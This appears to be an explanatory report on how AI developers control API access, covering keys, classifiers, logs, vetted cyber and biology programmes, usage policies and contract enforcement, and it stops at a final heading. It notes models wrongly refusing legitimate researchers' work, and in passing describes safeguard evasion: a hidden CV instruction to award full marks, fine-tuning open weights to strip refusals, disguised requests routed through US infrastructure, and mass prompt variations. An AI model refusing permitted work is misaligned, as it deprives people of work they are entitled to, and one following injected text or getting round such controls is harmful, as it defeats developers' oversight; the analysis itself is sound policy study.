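# Restricting and monitoring AI use through an API: technical limits, legal limits and responsibility for risk

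## What a developer controls when it serves a model through an API

An application programming interface (API) lets one company's software send requests to another company's computers and receive answers. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sell access to their AI models through APIs. The developer (the company that trained and serves the model) keeps the model on servers it controls, and customers pay to send it text, images or sound and get the output back. Customers never receive the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model without the developer.

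Every request passes through a service that the developer runs, so the developer can choose its customers, forbid some uses, block particular requests, monitor traffic and cut off customers' access. The technical limits of these powers have legal consequences. While EU legislators were still negotiating the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, Küspert, Moës and Dunlop (2023) argued in *The value chain of general-purpose AI* that lawmakers needed to understand how a model gets from its developer into finished products in order to assign duties to the party best equipped to carry them out.

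### The parties, and a recruitment firm

A developer usually reaches the person who reads the answer through at least one other company. An application builder is a customer that builds its own product on the developer's API, and an end user is a person who uses that product. Some application builders go through an intermediary instead of dealing with the developer, which means a cloud company or reseller that gives third parties direct access to the developer's model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* for Claude covers all of these groups, including end users.

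Intermediaries differ in how much of the service they run. Anthropic's *API overview* distinguishes cloud platforms that Anthropic operates, such as Microsoft Foundry, from those that the cloud company operates, such as Amazon Bedrock. Customers on both kinds of platform log in through the cloud company's identity system. On platforms that the cloud company operates, it may also run some of the controls described below.

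Suppose a recruitment firm builds a CV-screening tool on a model API. The firm opens an account with the model's developer and writes software that sends the model a job description, one applicant's CV and a standing instruction to score the match from 1 to 10 and give reasons. Employers subscribe to the tool. Their hiring staff upload the CVs, get back a ranked list and use it to decide whom to interview. The firm is the application builder, and the hiring staff are the end users. The applicants whose CVs are scored have no account and never see the tool. The firm buys directly from the developer, so there is no intermediary.

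### One request from start to finish

To send requests, the firm's software needs an API key, a secret string of characters that accompanies each request and ties it to an account. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, every request counts towards a particular organisation and project and carries a unique number, and a revoked key stops working within a few seconds. The developer can also limit where its models are available and how much customers use them. Anthropic serves only certain countries and regions. It also caps monthly spending, requests per minute and tokens (fragments of words) per minute, which it says is "to prevent misuse and manage capacity".

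The text itself comes partly from the recruitment firm, which wrote the standing instruction, and partly from the hiring staff, who supplied the CV. The developer's own rules rank above both, and the developer has tried to train them into the model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command that runs from OpenAI to the application builder to the user. Neither the builder nor the user can override the hard rules, most of which are prohibitions, such as those on helping with catastrophic or physical harm. Their instructions can change defaults such as tone and format. The firm can therefore set the scoring scale and make the answers terse, but no instruction it writes is supposed to make the model help with a bomb.

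Anthropic has a similar ranking. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith name Anthropic, the companies that build on its API and the end users as the parties whose instructions should carry weight with the model. The model should also consider other people's interests, but it should not give their instructions that weight. If an applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to award full marks, the model should not follow it. Both companies are describing intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully behave as it intends. OpenAI also points out that a model has access only to the current exchange, so it rarely has information about how someone will use the answer.

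The developer does not automatically learn who the end user is. When any employer's staff upload a CV to a recruitment firm's application, for example, it reaches the developer under the firm's key. OpenAI therefore recommends, but does not require, that application builders attach a "safety identifier", a stable code for each end user. The builder makes the code by scrambling an email address or internal user number, so that OpenAI gets no personal details. OpenAI can then block one user without blocking the builder's other customers. Other precautions are also up to the builder. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises builders to make users register, limit how much text they can enter, and have a person review outputs before use, especially in high-stakes fields.

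A request can fail at several points. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three:

- The API returns an error code because the input fails a validation check.
- A classifier, a model that sorts requests or answers into allowed and suspect, cuts off the answer partway. The customer's software then receives the text so far, a marker that reads "refusal", and a category such as "cyber".
- The model's own answer is a refusal, in ordinary prose.

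The customer's software receives an error only when a validation check fails. A classifier's refusal arrives as a technically successful response, so a customer that counts only errors will miss it. OpenAI sometimes holds back the whole answer while it runs extra checks, and if a check fails, the customer receives no text.

If nothing intervenes, the answer goes to the recruitment firm's software, and the firm decides what the hiring staff see. The firm can remove the reasons, average the score with its own score or discard the result. The developer shapes the text until it is sent but has no technical control over it afterwards.

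A developer can keep records of how customers use its API. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or it is needed to prevent harm. These logs may contain customers' requests, the model's answers and the results of classifiers. Some features need to store other data to work. Uploaded files, for example, are kept until someone deletes them or they expire. Customers can apply for zero data retention, under which OpenAI does not store their requests and answers, although it still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material.

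Some controls respond to a series of requests rather than a single one. When an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If high-risk requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days later, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to the model.

### What changes once the weights are public

A developer can take none of these steps with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Küspert and colleagues write that developer and customer interact continuously through an API but only once for a download. The downloader then runs the model on their own or rented machines, without a key or a log, and with a classifier only if they install one.

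OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that determined attackers could train these open-weight models further to remove their refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or revoke access. Businesses that wanted the API's safeguards might have to rebuild them. Testing before release therefore matters much more for open-weight models. OpenAI trained the larger model for harmful biological and cyber tasks, as an attacker might, and released the two models after concluding that even the version trained for harm stayed below its threshold for high risk.

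A developer can shut down a model it hosts. OpenAI shut down its Videos API on 24 September 2026, according to its documentation. API customers had no copy of the model to keep using.

The power to cut people off has been of some practical use. In a submission to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) said that it and Microsoft had disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The company argued that if the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI. The point about hardware is right, though it comes from a company that makes its money from hosted models. We also don't know how much the hackers lost when their accounts were closed, since they may have turned to another model. In the same submission, OpenAI acknowledged the benefits of open weights, which let academics study a model's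 internals and let users run the model on their own devices and adapt it freely.

### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the general idea its name and defines it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which the developer sets up by technical and often bureaucratic means. The interaction should prevent harmful use, whether or not the user intends harm, and stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system.

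Shevlane starts from the fact that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer that shares the file can only decide how much of it to share, and Shevlane holds that no amount is right, because a user who knows enough to do beneficial things with the model also knows enough to do harmful ones. His example is DialoGPT, a chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. Researchers at Microsoft published the model but held back the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the full chatbot. An API lets people use a model without getting the file, so the developer can allow some uses and block others.

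Shevlane calls the restrictions on direct use "use controls" and divides them into software-level and procedural controls. Software-level controls are part of the AI system. The developer can train the model so that it never learns a dangerous capability, or add a classifier that filters its outputs. Procedural controls are part of the process for getting access. A developer that does not want its language model used for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from the training data, which would presumably make the model worse for everyone else, or it could vet its customers and turn away those who plan to offer diagnoses. In the recruitment firm's case, the hard rules trained into the model and the classifiers are software-level controls, while the account, the regional limits and the review of logs are procedural.

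The remaining part of the scheme is what Shevlane calls modification and reproduction controls, which stop users from altering the system or building their own version. He thinks the use controls cannot work without them. If a developer carefully trains a model but then publishes the weights, code and training data, a user can retrain the model until it acquires a capability the developer left out. The user can also repeat the whole training run with different data, or with a changed loss function (the formula that scores the model's errors during training) that no longer penalizes unsafe behaviour. Procedural controls have the same problem, because even careful vetting achieves little if an approved customer can pass a copy to people the developer refused.

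The argument is strong where the weights are public. With an API it becomes a matter of degree, because customers can still train a new model on the outputs they receive. Shevlane suggests quotas on requests as one defence, so the same cap can limit both use and reproduction of the model.

Structured access does not strictly require a developer to run the model on its own servers. Shevlane reviews ways to protect a model that runs on the user's machine, including licence keys, encrypted weights and a technique that makes the model's performance collapse if anyone changes its weights. He considers this "an uphill struggle", partly because the developer cannot monitor how people use the copy, but self-driving cars may need this approach because they cannot rely on an internet connection. A developer that hosts a model can still let customers fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their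 own examples, while keeping the weights on its servers and vetting the changes. Outside researchers could also send in code that analyses the model's internals and receive only the results. Shevlane does not cover legal instruments such as licences. In response to the worry that structured access concentrates power in developers, he proposes that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access.

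### GPT-3 as the early case

The main example in Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI opened to selected customers through an API in June 2020. A year earlier, by contrast, OpenAI had released GPT-2, a weaker predecessor, in stages, and it published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for keeping GPT-3 on its servers: the API would bring in revenue, the models were too large and expensive for most organisations to run, and an API made it easier to respond to misuse. With an open release, "access cannot be adjusted" if harmful applications turn up. Shevlane connects this last reason to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that by the time a technology's effects are clear, they are already irreversible. A developer can partly avoid the dilemma if it can withdraw its model or restrict its use after release.

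Shevlane describes how OpenAI's early rules sorted uses into three groups. OpenAI regarded some uses, such as extracting keywords from a passage, as generally safe. It banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Applications needed OpenAI's approval before they went live, and OpenAI could monitor them afterwards and cut off a customer that broke the rules. Shevlane gives no figures on how often customers broke them.

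When OpenAI judged an application, its main concern was how open-ended the product was. A product that let anyone generate unlimited text on any subject invited misuse, whereas a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions would probably be approved. A builder could restrict a chatbot in this way without retraining the model. The builder's software added each user's question to the end of a fixed template, which contained two mathematics questions with correct answers and a question about a presidential election with a polite refusal. The builder hoped the model would continue the pattern. Shevlane adds that because the template went to OpenAI's servers with every question, OpenAI could in theory notice if a builder later loosened it and turned the mathematics chatbot into a general one.

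## Deciding who may use the model

A developer can turn customers away before they send any requests. OpenAI relied heavily on this power in GPT-3's early years, when it required each application to get its approval before launch. It dropped that requirement in late 2022 and has since brought approval back for a few kinds of customer. An ordinary customer now needs little more than an account, a payment method and a location in a supported country. Customers who want help with the riskiest kinds of work have to prove who they are and what they do.

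### OpenAI's approval of applications, 2021 to 2026

The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) shows how the approval process loosened. On 12 March 2021 OpenAI added detailed requirements for the uses it judged case by case. Review before launch let OpenAI refuse a harmful product before anybody had used it. But builders had to wait, and OpenAI's reviewers had to assess every new product. They also had to rely largely on the builder's own description, since the product had no users yet.

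On 9 March 2022 OpenAI reorganised its guidelines into an "App Review", and in June it set out categories of applications with requirements for each. Builders could then look up what OpenAI would ask of them, but the published categories presumably also helped dishonest builders describe their products in acceptable terms.

From 25 October 2022, builders still had to submit their applications to OpenAI, but they could launch without waiting for an answer as long as they followed its policies. OpenAI lost the chance to stop a bad product before launch, though it still had a record of what each builder said it was making.

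OpenAI gave up that record two weeks later. On 9 November 2022 it stopped requiring builders to register their applications and said it would look for violations through automated and manual monitoring. Monitoring let OpenAI judge a product by its traffic instead of by what the builder promised on an application form. OpenAI could also take on many more customers without hiring reviewers at the same rate. But reviewers no longer had a stated purpose to compare the traffic with, so they had to guess what a product was for. The recruitment firm can now launch its CV-screening tool without describing it to OpenAI first.

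OpenAI reintroduced an approval requirement for some customers on 20 November 2026. Under the current policy, anyone who wants to use its models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence needs its approval. OpenAI may also exempt particular partners from some of its prohibitions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. An exemption covers only that partner and that use.

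OpenAI now requires prior approval for intermediaries too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) gives OpenAI's examples of model routers and AI gateways, which pass customers' requests on to AI models. Approved intermediaries must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards, investigate suspected misuse and enforce the rules consistently across their services. OpenAI says it requires this because people should meet the same safeguards whichever service they use.

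The recruitment firm does not need this approval, because using a model in a product does not by itself make a company an intermediary. OpenAI can therefore vet a fairly small number of companies, each of which may admit thousands of customers, without going back to reviewing every application. It still depends on those companies to choose their customers well, and it often cannot see who is behind a request that comes through them. The boundary between an intermediary and a company whose product uses a model may also be hard to draw. A chat application that passes on whatever its users type is such a product, but it gives those users nearly direct access to the model.

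### Identity documents and excluded countries

Anthropic began to ask some Claude users for government-issued identification in April 2026, according to Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026). The request can appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities or during routine checks. Under the procedure in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic does not accept scans, photocopies or digital IDs. An outside company, Persona, holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic says it does not train its models on this data.

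A new Anthropic privacy policy, effective from 8 July 2026, allows the company to ask users for an identity document, a selfie and a template of their facial geometry. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that this applies only to a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned. These users can appeal instead of losing their accounts outright. The check gives Anthropic an option between ignoring a suspicious account and closing it. A passport is good evidence that a real person holds the account, which helps against fake accounts created in bulk, but it doesn't show whether the flagged requests were harmful.

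Excluding whole countries is a cruder form of admission control, and it works only if the developer knows where a customer is. Anthropic can ban accounts created from unsupported locations, but in September 2026 Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* described how some users had evaded this restriction. One researcher in an unsupported region connected through virtual infrastructure in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Other requests came through a platform that served many life-science researchers, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers also disguised the purpose of their work. The admission checks missed them, and Anthropic cut them off only after monitoring revealed a pattern in their use of Claude.

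### Vetted access for cybersecurity work

Some capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. A model that finds software flaws helps both people who want to fix them and people who want to exploit them. If a developer blocks such requests for everyone, it also blocks security teams. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore keep strict safeguards for ordinary customers and relax them for customers they have vetted.

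In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It withheld the model from the public and gave access, through Project Glasswing, to launch partners that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations. It invited about 150 more in June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. *Project Glasswing*, an online summary of Anthropic's technical report on the model, adds that classifiers monitored the partners' requests for misuse but did not block them. Preventing misuse therefore depended almost entirely on choosing the right partners and keeping everyone else out.

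Fortune (2026) reported that an unauthorised group, one of whose members worked for an Anthropic contractor, had gained access to the model. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic investigated and found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

The US government soon began to influence who could use Anthropic's models as well. In June 2026 Anthropic launched a Mythos model, then suspended access to it after the government raised security concerns, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*. The government lifted its export restrictions on Claude Mythos 5 and the related Claude Fable 5 some weeks later. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reported that even then only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5.

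By October Anthropic had opened applications for newer Mythos models to a much wider group. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers. An individual with a paid account can apply for the lowest, Defense Access, by submitting a photo ID and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. OpenAI's programme began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak and divides it into two tiers, Blue and Red.

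| Tier | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, response to attacks, checks on whether a reported flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks on computer systems, development of attack tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
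| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to specialised cyber models |

Anthropic requires more evidence for higher tiers of access. For Red Team Access, an established testing firm can show a professional accreditation or a recent public credit for discovering a vulnerability. A smaller firm without such proof must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent contract, test report or client reference. A company's own testing team must confirm that someone with authority over the target system approves every test in advance. Anthropic reviews each application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

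OpenAI requires a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest cyber model. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, API customers must by default also send their requests from network addresses on an agreed list. Individuals cannot apply for Daybreak Red. To get Daybreak Blue, they must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they must also pass a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, the kind of identity check that some laws require of banks.

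Vetted customers still face restrictions. In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it stops working) and the mass destruction of data. Both companies warn that their models will still refuse some legitimate work from approved users.

Approved customers also have to accept more record-keeping. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required requests to its Mythos-class models and the answers to be stored for 30 days, even for customers that otherwise have zero data retention (*Data retention practices for Covered Models*, 2026). Anthropic says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get through. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open conversations that automated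 systems have flagged, and a log that the reviewers cannot change records every access.

The Cyber Verification Program requires members to allow data storage, though some organisations are exempt. Customers who use Claude through Google's cloud platform must accept a safety addendum and turn on data sharing with Anthropic before their approval takes effect. OpenAI treats approval and data retention separately, so approval for Daybreak neither includes nor rules out zero data retention.

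### Vetted access for biology

Biologists have waited longer for access. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a classifier sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reports that a new classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests. Most of the benefit went to patients, students and clinicians, but Fable 5 still would not help with professional biology or drug development.

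Anthropic explains that legitimate and dangerous biology often involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen they want to prevent. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. In such cases, the text of a request gives a classifier little evidence of whether the work is legitimate, so it helps to know that the request comes from a vaccine laboratory.

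In 2025 Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers after manually checking their organisation's legitimacy, information security and compliance with Anthropic's policies. In late August 2026 it said it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

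OpenAI gives institutions special access for life science research and expects them to monitor their own staff. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to show that their research fits their institution's mission. Approved uses range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. The terms call for channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person responsible for insider threats. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives more detailed answers on dual-use subjects to selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI still blocks answers associated with weapons and monitors these customers for abuse.

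### Intent, shared accounts and wrongful refusals

An identity check establishes a person's name, and a professional certificate establishes some training, but neither shows what the person will do next. A qualified tester who has turned to crime can produce the same documents as an honest colleague. OpenAI writes in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse", but that they reduce the risk in combination with its other safeguards. Anthropic likewise accepts that sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and the disguised biology requests it found in September confirm this.

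Knowing who a customer is can still help after misuse has happened, because the developer can hold that customer responsible. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, giving false information in an application is a serious breach of contract, and the customer is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. If a breach of the terms leads to claims by third parties, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. A security firm with a reputation and money to lose has much more reason to take these terms seriously than a state-backed group that applies through a front company.

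Approved customers might also share or sell their access. Both companies forbid this and have added technical obstacles. API keys are easy to pass on, so Anthropic requires them to be off for its two higher tiers, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting them for Defense Access as well. If an Anthropic API customer exceeds the user limit for a higher tier, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back under the limit. OpenAI's individual users must keep a login credential on a physical key that nobody can copy.

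Similar limits apply to resale inside a product. Anthropic requires a separate approval for each service or product that uses the relaxed safeguards on customers' behalf, and it does not yet approve any product that lets customers write their own prompts to the model. OpenAI limits Daybreak to internal use and sends firms that want to serve customers to a separate partner programme. These rules make it harder to use a stolen or resold login, but they do little to stop an approved employee from asking a question for somebody else and passing on the answer.

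Strict checks also shut out people with good reasons to apply. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher wrote that Anthropic had approved them at once, but OpenAI kept refusing them even though they had passed the identity check. Support staff told them that nothing could be done. This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not disclose. However, OpenAI acknowledges that a technical problem in its verification process led it to remove some individual users' access. Those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of success. OpenAI's support staff cannot overrule a refusal or explain the checks behind it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days.

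The developers reply that people they turn away can still use the ordinary models. Anthropic defends its broad block on biology by arguing that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed Fable 5 for all users by weeks or months. OpenAI calls its approach to biology conservative and admits that it can cause "high friction" for some researchers. These arguments are more convincing for biology, where a single successful attack could kill a great many people, than for everyday security work. A defender who waits weeks for approval may leave a flaw unrepaired, and attackers can look for the same flaw with other tools. On their programme pages, the companies give no figures for how many legitimate applicants they refuse or how many approved users they later catch misusing their access, so outsiders cannot tell whether the checks are too strict or too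 loose.

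## Usage policies: what they forbid and whom they bind

A customer that has passed the admission checks must still follow the developer's usage policy, a contractually binding list of forbidden and restricted uses. These policies cover more uses than developers block technically. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) reports that models answered requests for medical, financial and legal advice even though their developers' terms restricted it.

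### Bans, conditions and approvals

OpenAI's current policy bans some uses outright, including weapons development, fraud, real-money gambling and political campaigning. It allows others on conditions. A company can build a tool that gives tailored legal or medical advice if a licensed professional is appropriately involved. It can automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, such as housing, credit and employment, if a person reviews them. Use by law enforcement needs OpenAI's approval.

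Because employment is a sensitive area, the recruitment firm's CV-screening tool is allowed only with human review. Changing the tool's design could put it under a different rule.

| What the firm's software does | OpenAI's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks CVs for hiring staff, who read them and choose whom to interview | High-stakes actions need human review | Allowed |
| Rejects every applicant who scores below 6 | High-stakes actions need human review | Forbidden unless a person reviews the rejections |
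| Guesses applicants' ethnicity from their CVs | No inferring of sensitive attributes | Forbidden |
| Judges employees' moods from recorded meetings | No inferring of emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons | Forbidden |
| Sorts case files for a police force | No law enforcement use without approval | Needs approval |

An employer with 400 applicants may use a model to score their CVs and open only the 20 with the highest scores. A person then chooses whom to interview, but nobody reads the other 380 CVs, so in practice the model's scores determine those rejections. OpenAI does not specify how closely a human reviewer must look, or whether someone must check the rejections as well as the shortlist.

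OpenAI also bans evaluating or profiling people based on their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data". A narrow reading of this ban is more plausible than one that covers almost any assessment of a job applicant, because OpenAI would hardly require human review of employment decisions if it banned all scoring of applicants. A tool that compares work experience with a job description is probably acceptable, but one that scores personality probably isn't.

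Anthropic divides its policy into standards that apply to everyone, requirements for high-risk uses, and guidelines for particular products such as consumer chatbots and services for minors. It does not exclude any industry entirely, so an arms manufacturer could presumably use Claude for its payroll. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026. According to the summary, high-risk uses, which include employment, need review by a qualified person, disclosure that AI is involved, and independent safety controls. Anthropic's 2024 policy, which Henderson and Lemley quote, specified that a professional in the field had to review the content or decision before it became final.

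It is less clear whether these requirements apply to a firm that sells only to employers. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited them to outputs that consumers see and exempted business-to-business uses. The recruitment firm could have claimed that exemption, even though its scores affect individual applicants. Anthropic now describes the covered uses as those with an elevated risk of harm to individuals, without mentioning consumers, so the firm would be unwise to rely on the old exemption.

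Google's March 2023 policy, which Henderson and Lemley also quote, banned illegal or dangerous activities, sexually explicit content and deceptive impersonation. Google also forbade customers to process sensitive personal information without legally required consents, so a recruitment firm would have had to make sure it handled CVs lawfully. According to Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Google had no explicit ban on political campaigning in April 2024, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic.

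### Thirty policies compared

Klyman compared the policies of 30 developers. He read each one line by line, listed every distinct forbidden use, and checked all the policies against the combined list of 127 uses. Anthropic's policy named 69 of them, OpenAI's 46 and the AI search company Perplexity's 12. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, harm to children in 21 and weapons in 7.

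Klyman takes the prominence of misinformation in the policies as a sign that some developers may worry more about politics and reputation than about harm or legal liability. The counts are weak evidence for this because they include only explicit mentions. All 30 developers forbid content that breaks the law, so even a policy that does not name child sexual abuse material forbids it, and a short policy can be as strict as a long one.

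The differences between policies make enforcement hard for intermediaries. Amazon's cloud service, for example, offered its own models alongside those of Anthropic and five other developers. Anthropic's policy matched each of the others on less than 60% of Klyman's categories. Amazon would have to enforce several sets of rules or apply the strictest version of each rule to every model, and Klyman saw little evidence that intermediaries had built the tools to do either.

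Klyman also argues that developers use these policies to shift responsibility to users, who often cannot take it on. A ban on promoting self-harm makes sense for someone who wants to spread such material, but it does little for a person in crisis who asks a chatbot for help, because that person's safety depends on how the model answers. He expects companies to comply because they fear legal trouble, but he doubts the policies change how the average individual behaves. Developers rarely publish how they enforce their policies.

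### How the policy enters the contract

The recruitment firm accepts the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement by clicking "I agree", accepting an order form or using the service. The agreement incorporates OpenAI's usage policies, so breaching the policies also breaches the contract. If the documents conflict, an order form takes precedence over the policies, so a large customer may be able to negotiate different rules, which the public would not see.

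OpenAI can change the policies by posting a new version. If it decides that a change materially affects customers, it must give at least 30 days' notice, unless the law requires it to act faster. OpenAI dated its latest changes 21 October 2026, 30 days before they took effect. *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026) describes the new wording on high-stakes uses as a clarification. A customer that keeps using the service accepts the changes. However, if OpenAI and the customer both signed an order form before the notice, the earlier policies generally apply until renewal, so two firms with identical products may be under different rules.

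The firm promises not to break the policies or permit its end users to break them. It is responsible for everything that happens under its account, including what people do through its application. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) add that customers must ensure their end users follow the API documentation. OpenAI largely lets the firm decide how to do this. The obvious way is to copy the relevant rules into the firm's contracts with employers, reserve the right to suspend those employers, and design the software to make the forbidden uses difficult.

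### End users and applicants

The hiring staff deal with the recruitment firm and may not know which developer's model it uses. They have no agreement with OpenAI unless they have their own accounts. xAI (2025), which develops the Grok models, states in its customer terms that end users have no direct contract with it and that the customer is responsible for them. A developer can write in its policy that the rules apply to end users, as Anthropic does, but it has a contract claim against a user only if that user has agreed to the rules.

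Applicants have even less connection to the developer. Suppose an employer sets the tool to reject low-scoring applicants automatically, and a qualified applicant never gets an interview. OpenAI's rule on human review is partly meant to protect that applicant. But the Services Agreement excludes rights for third parties, so the applicant cannot sue under it to make OpenAI enforce the rule or to claim compensation from the recruitment firm. Any claim would have to rest on other law, such as discrimination law.

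### Suspension, damages and injunctions

OpenAI can limit or suspend a customer's access for any breach of the agreement or the policies. It promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer first but can act without warning where necessary. If the problem lies with one end user, OpenAI can ask the customer to suspend that user's account and may suspend it itself if the customer is slow. Ending the contract for a serious breach takes longer, because the customer has 30 days after written notice to fix it.

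Damages are more limited. The agreement lets OpenAI claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, when a customer breaks the use restrictions, but it generally caps each side's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the recruitment firm paid $30,000 in that time, OpenAI could recover no more than that for an ordinary breach. The cap does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

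It also doesn't apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's costs when an outsider sues. The recruitment firm must indemnify OpenAI against any outsider's claim related to its application, even if the firm followed every rule. If a rejected applicant sues OpenAI over the tool, the firm has to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages. The promise's value to OpenAI depends on how much money the firm has.

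In return, OpenAI indemnifies customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property. A customer loses this protection if it disabled or ignored relevant safety features, so it has a financial reason to leave them on.

Most disputes go to private arbitration, but either side can ask a court for an injunction to stop unauthorised use or abuse of the service. An injunction is more useful against a company with a known address than against an anonymous group abroad.

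### Why many terms may be hard to enforce

By late 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use. They think developers would face serious obstacles under US law, starting with copyright. Software companies usually enforce licences through copyright. A user who breaks the licence conditions loses permission to copy the program, so the company can sue for infringement. An AI developer probably has no copyright in a model's answers, because US law requires a human author. OpenAI's terms also assign any rights it has in the answers to the customer. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* recorded that clause as still in place in August 2026.

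Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects a model's weights either, since an automated process creates them and they are purely functional. The software that runs a model probably is protected, but others can write their own.

That leaves contract law, but federal copyright law preempts state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name, even when the material has no copyright protection. Courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court held that an ordinary contract escapes preemption because it binds only the people who agreed to it. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), another held that copyright law preempted a contract claim by Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius, which did not own the lyrics, had accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. In 2024 a federal judge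 in California rejected a similar attempt by X, formerly Twitter, to stop a company from collecting and selling public posts that X did not own.

A ban on training rival models on a model's outputs looks much like the terms in these cases, because it restricts the copying of material that the developer does not own. Rules on responsible use have a better chance of being enforced. Henderson and Lemley imagine a group that uses ChatGPT, without logging in, to write replies for a disinformation campaign. If OpenAI sued, the group could say that it had only copied text that OpenAI doesn't own. OpenAI could answer that it objected to the deception, which has little to do with copyright. Henderson and Lemley think a court might accept this answer, especially if the rule was narrow and specific.

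Other laws offer developers little help in enforcing usage policies. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people with lawful access to a computer do not break the federal anti-hacking law merely by using that access for a forbidden purpose. Henderson and Lemley conclude that breaking a usage policy is not hacking, and they think it would be a stretch to treat a cleverly worded prompt as hacking. Contract terms also bind only those who agreed to them, so if the recruitment firm publishes a model's answers, a stranger who copies them is not bound by the developer's terms.

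Developers may have their own reason to avoid court. They trained their models on material from other people's websites, perhaps sometimes against those sites' terms. If a developer won a ruling that strongly upheld terms of use, website owners could later cite that ruling against it.

### What closing the account achieves

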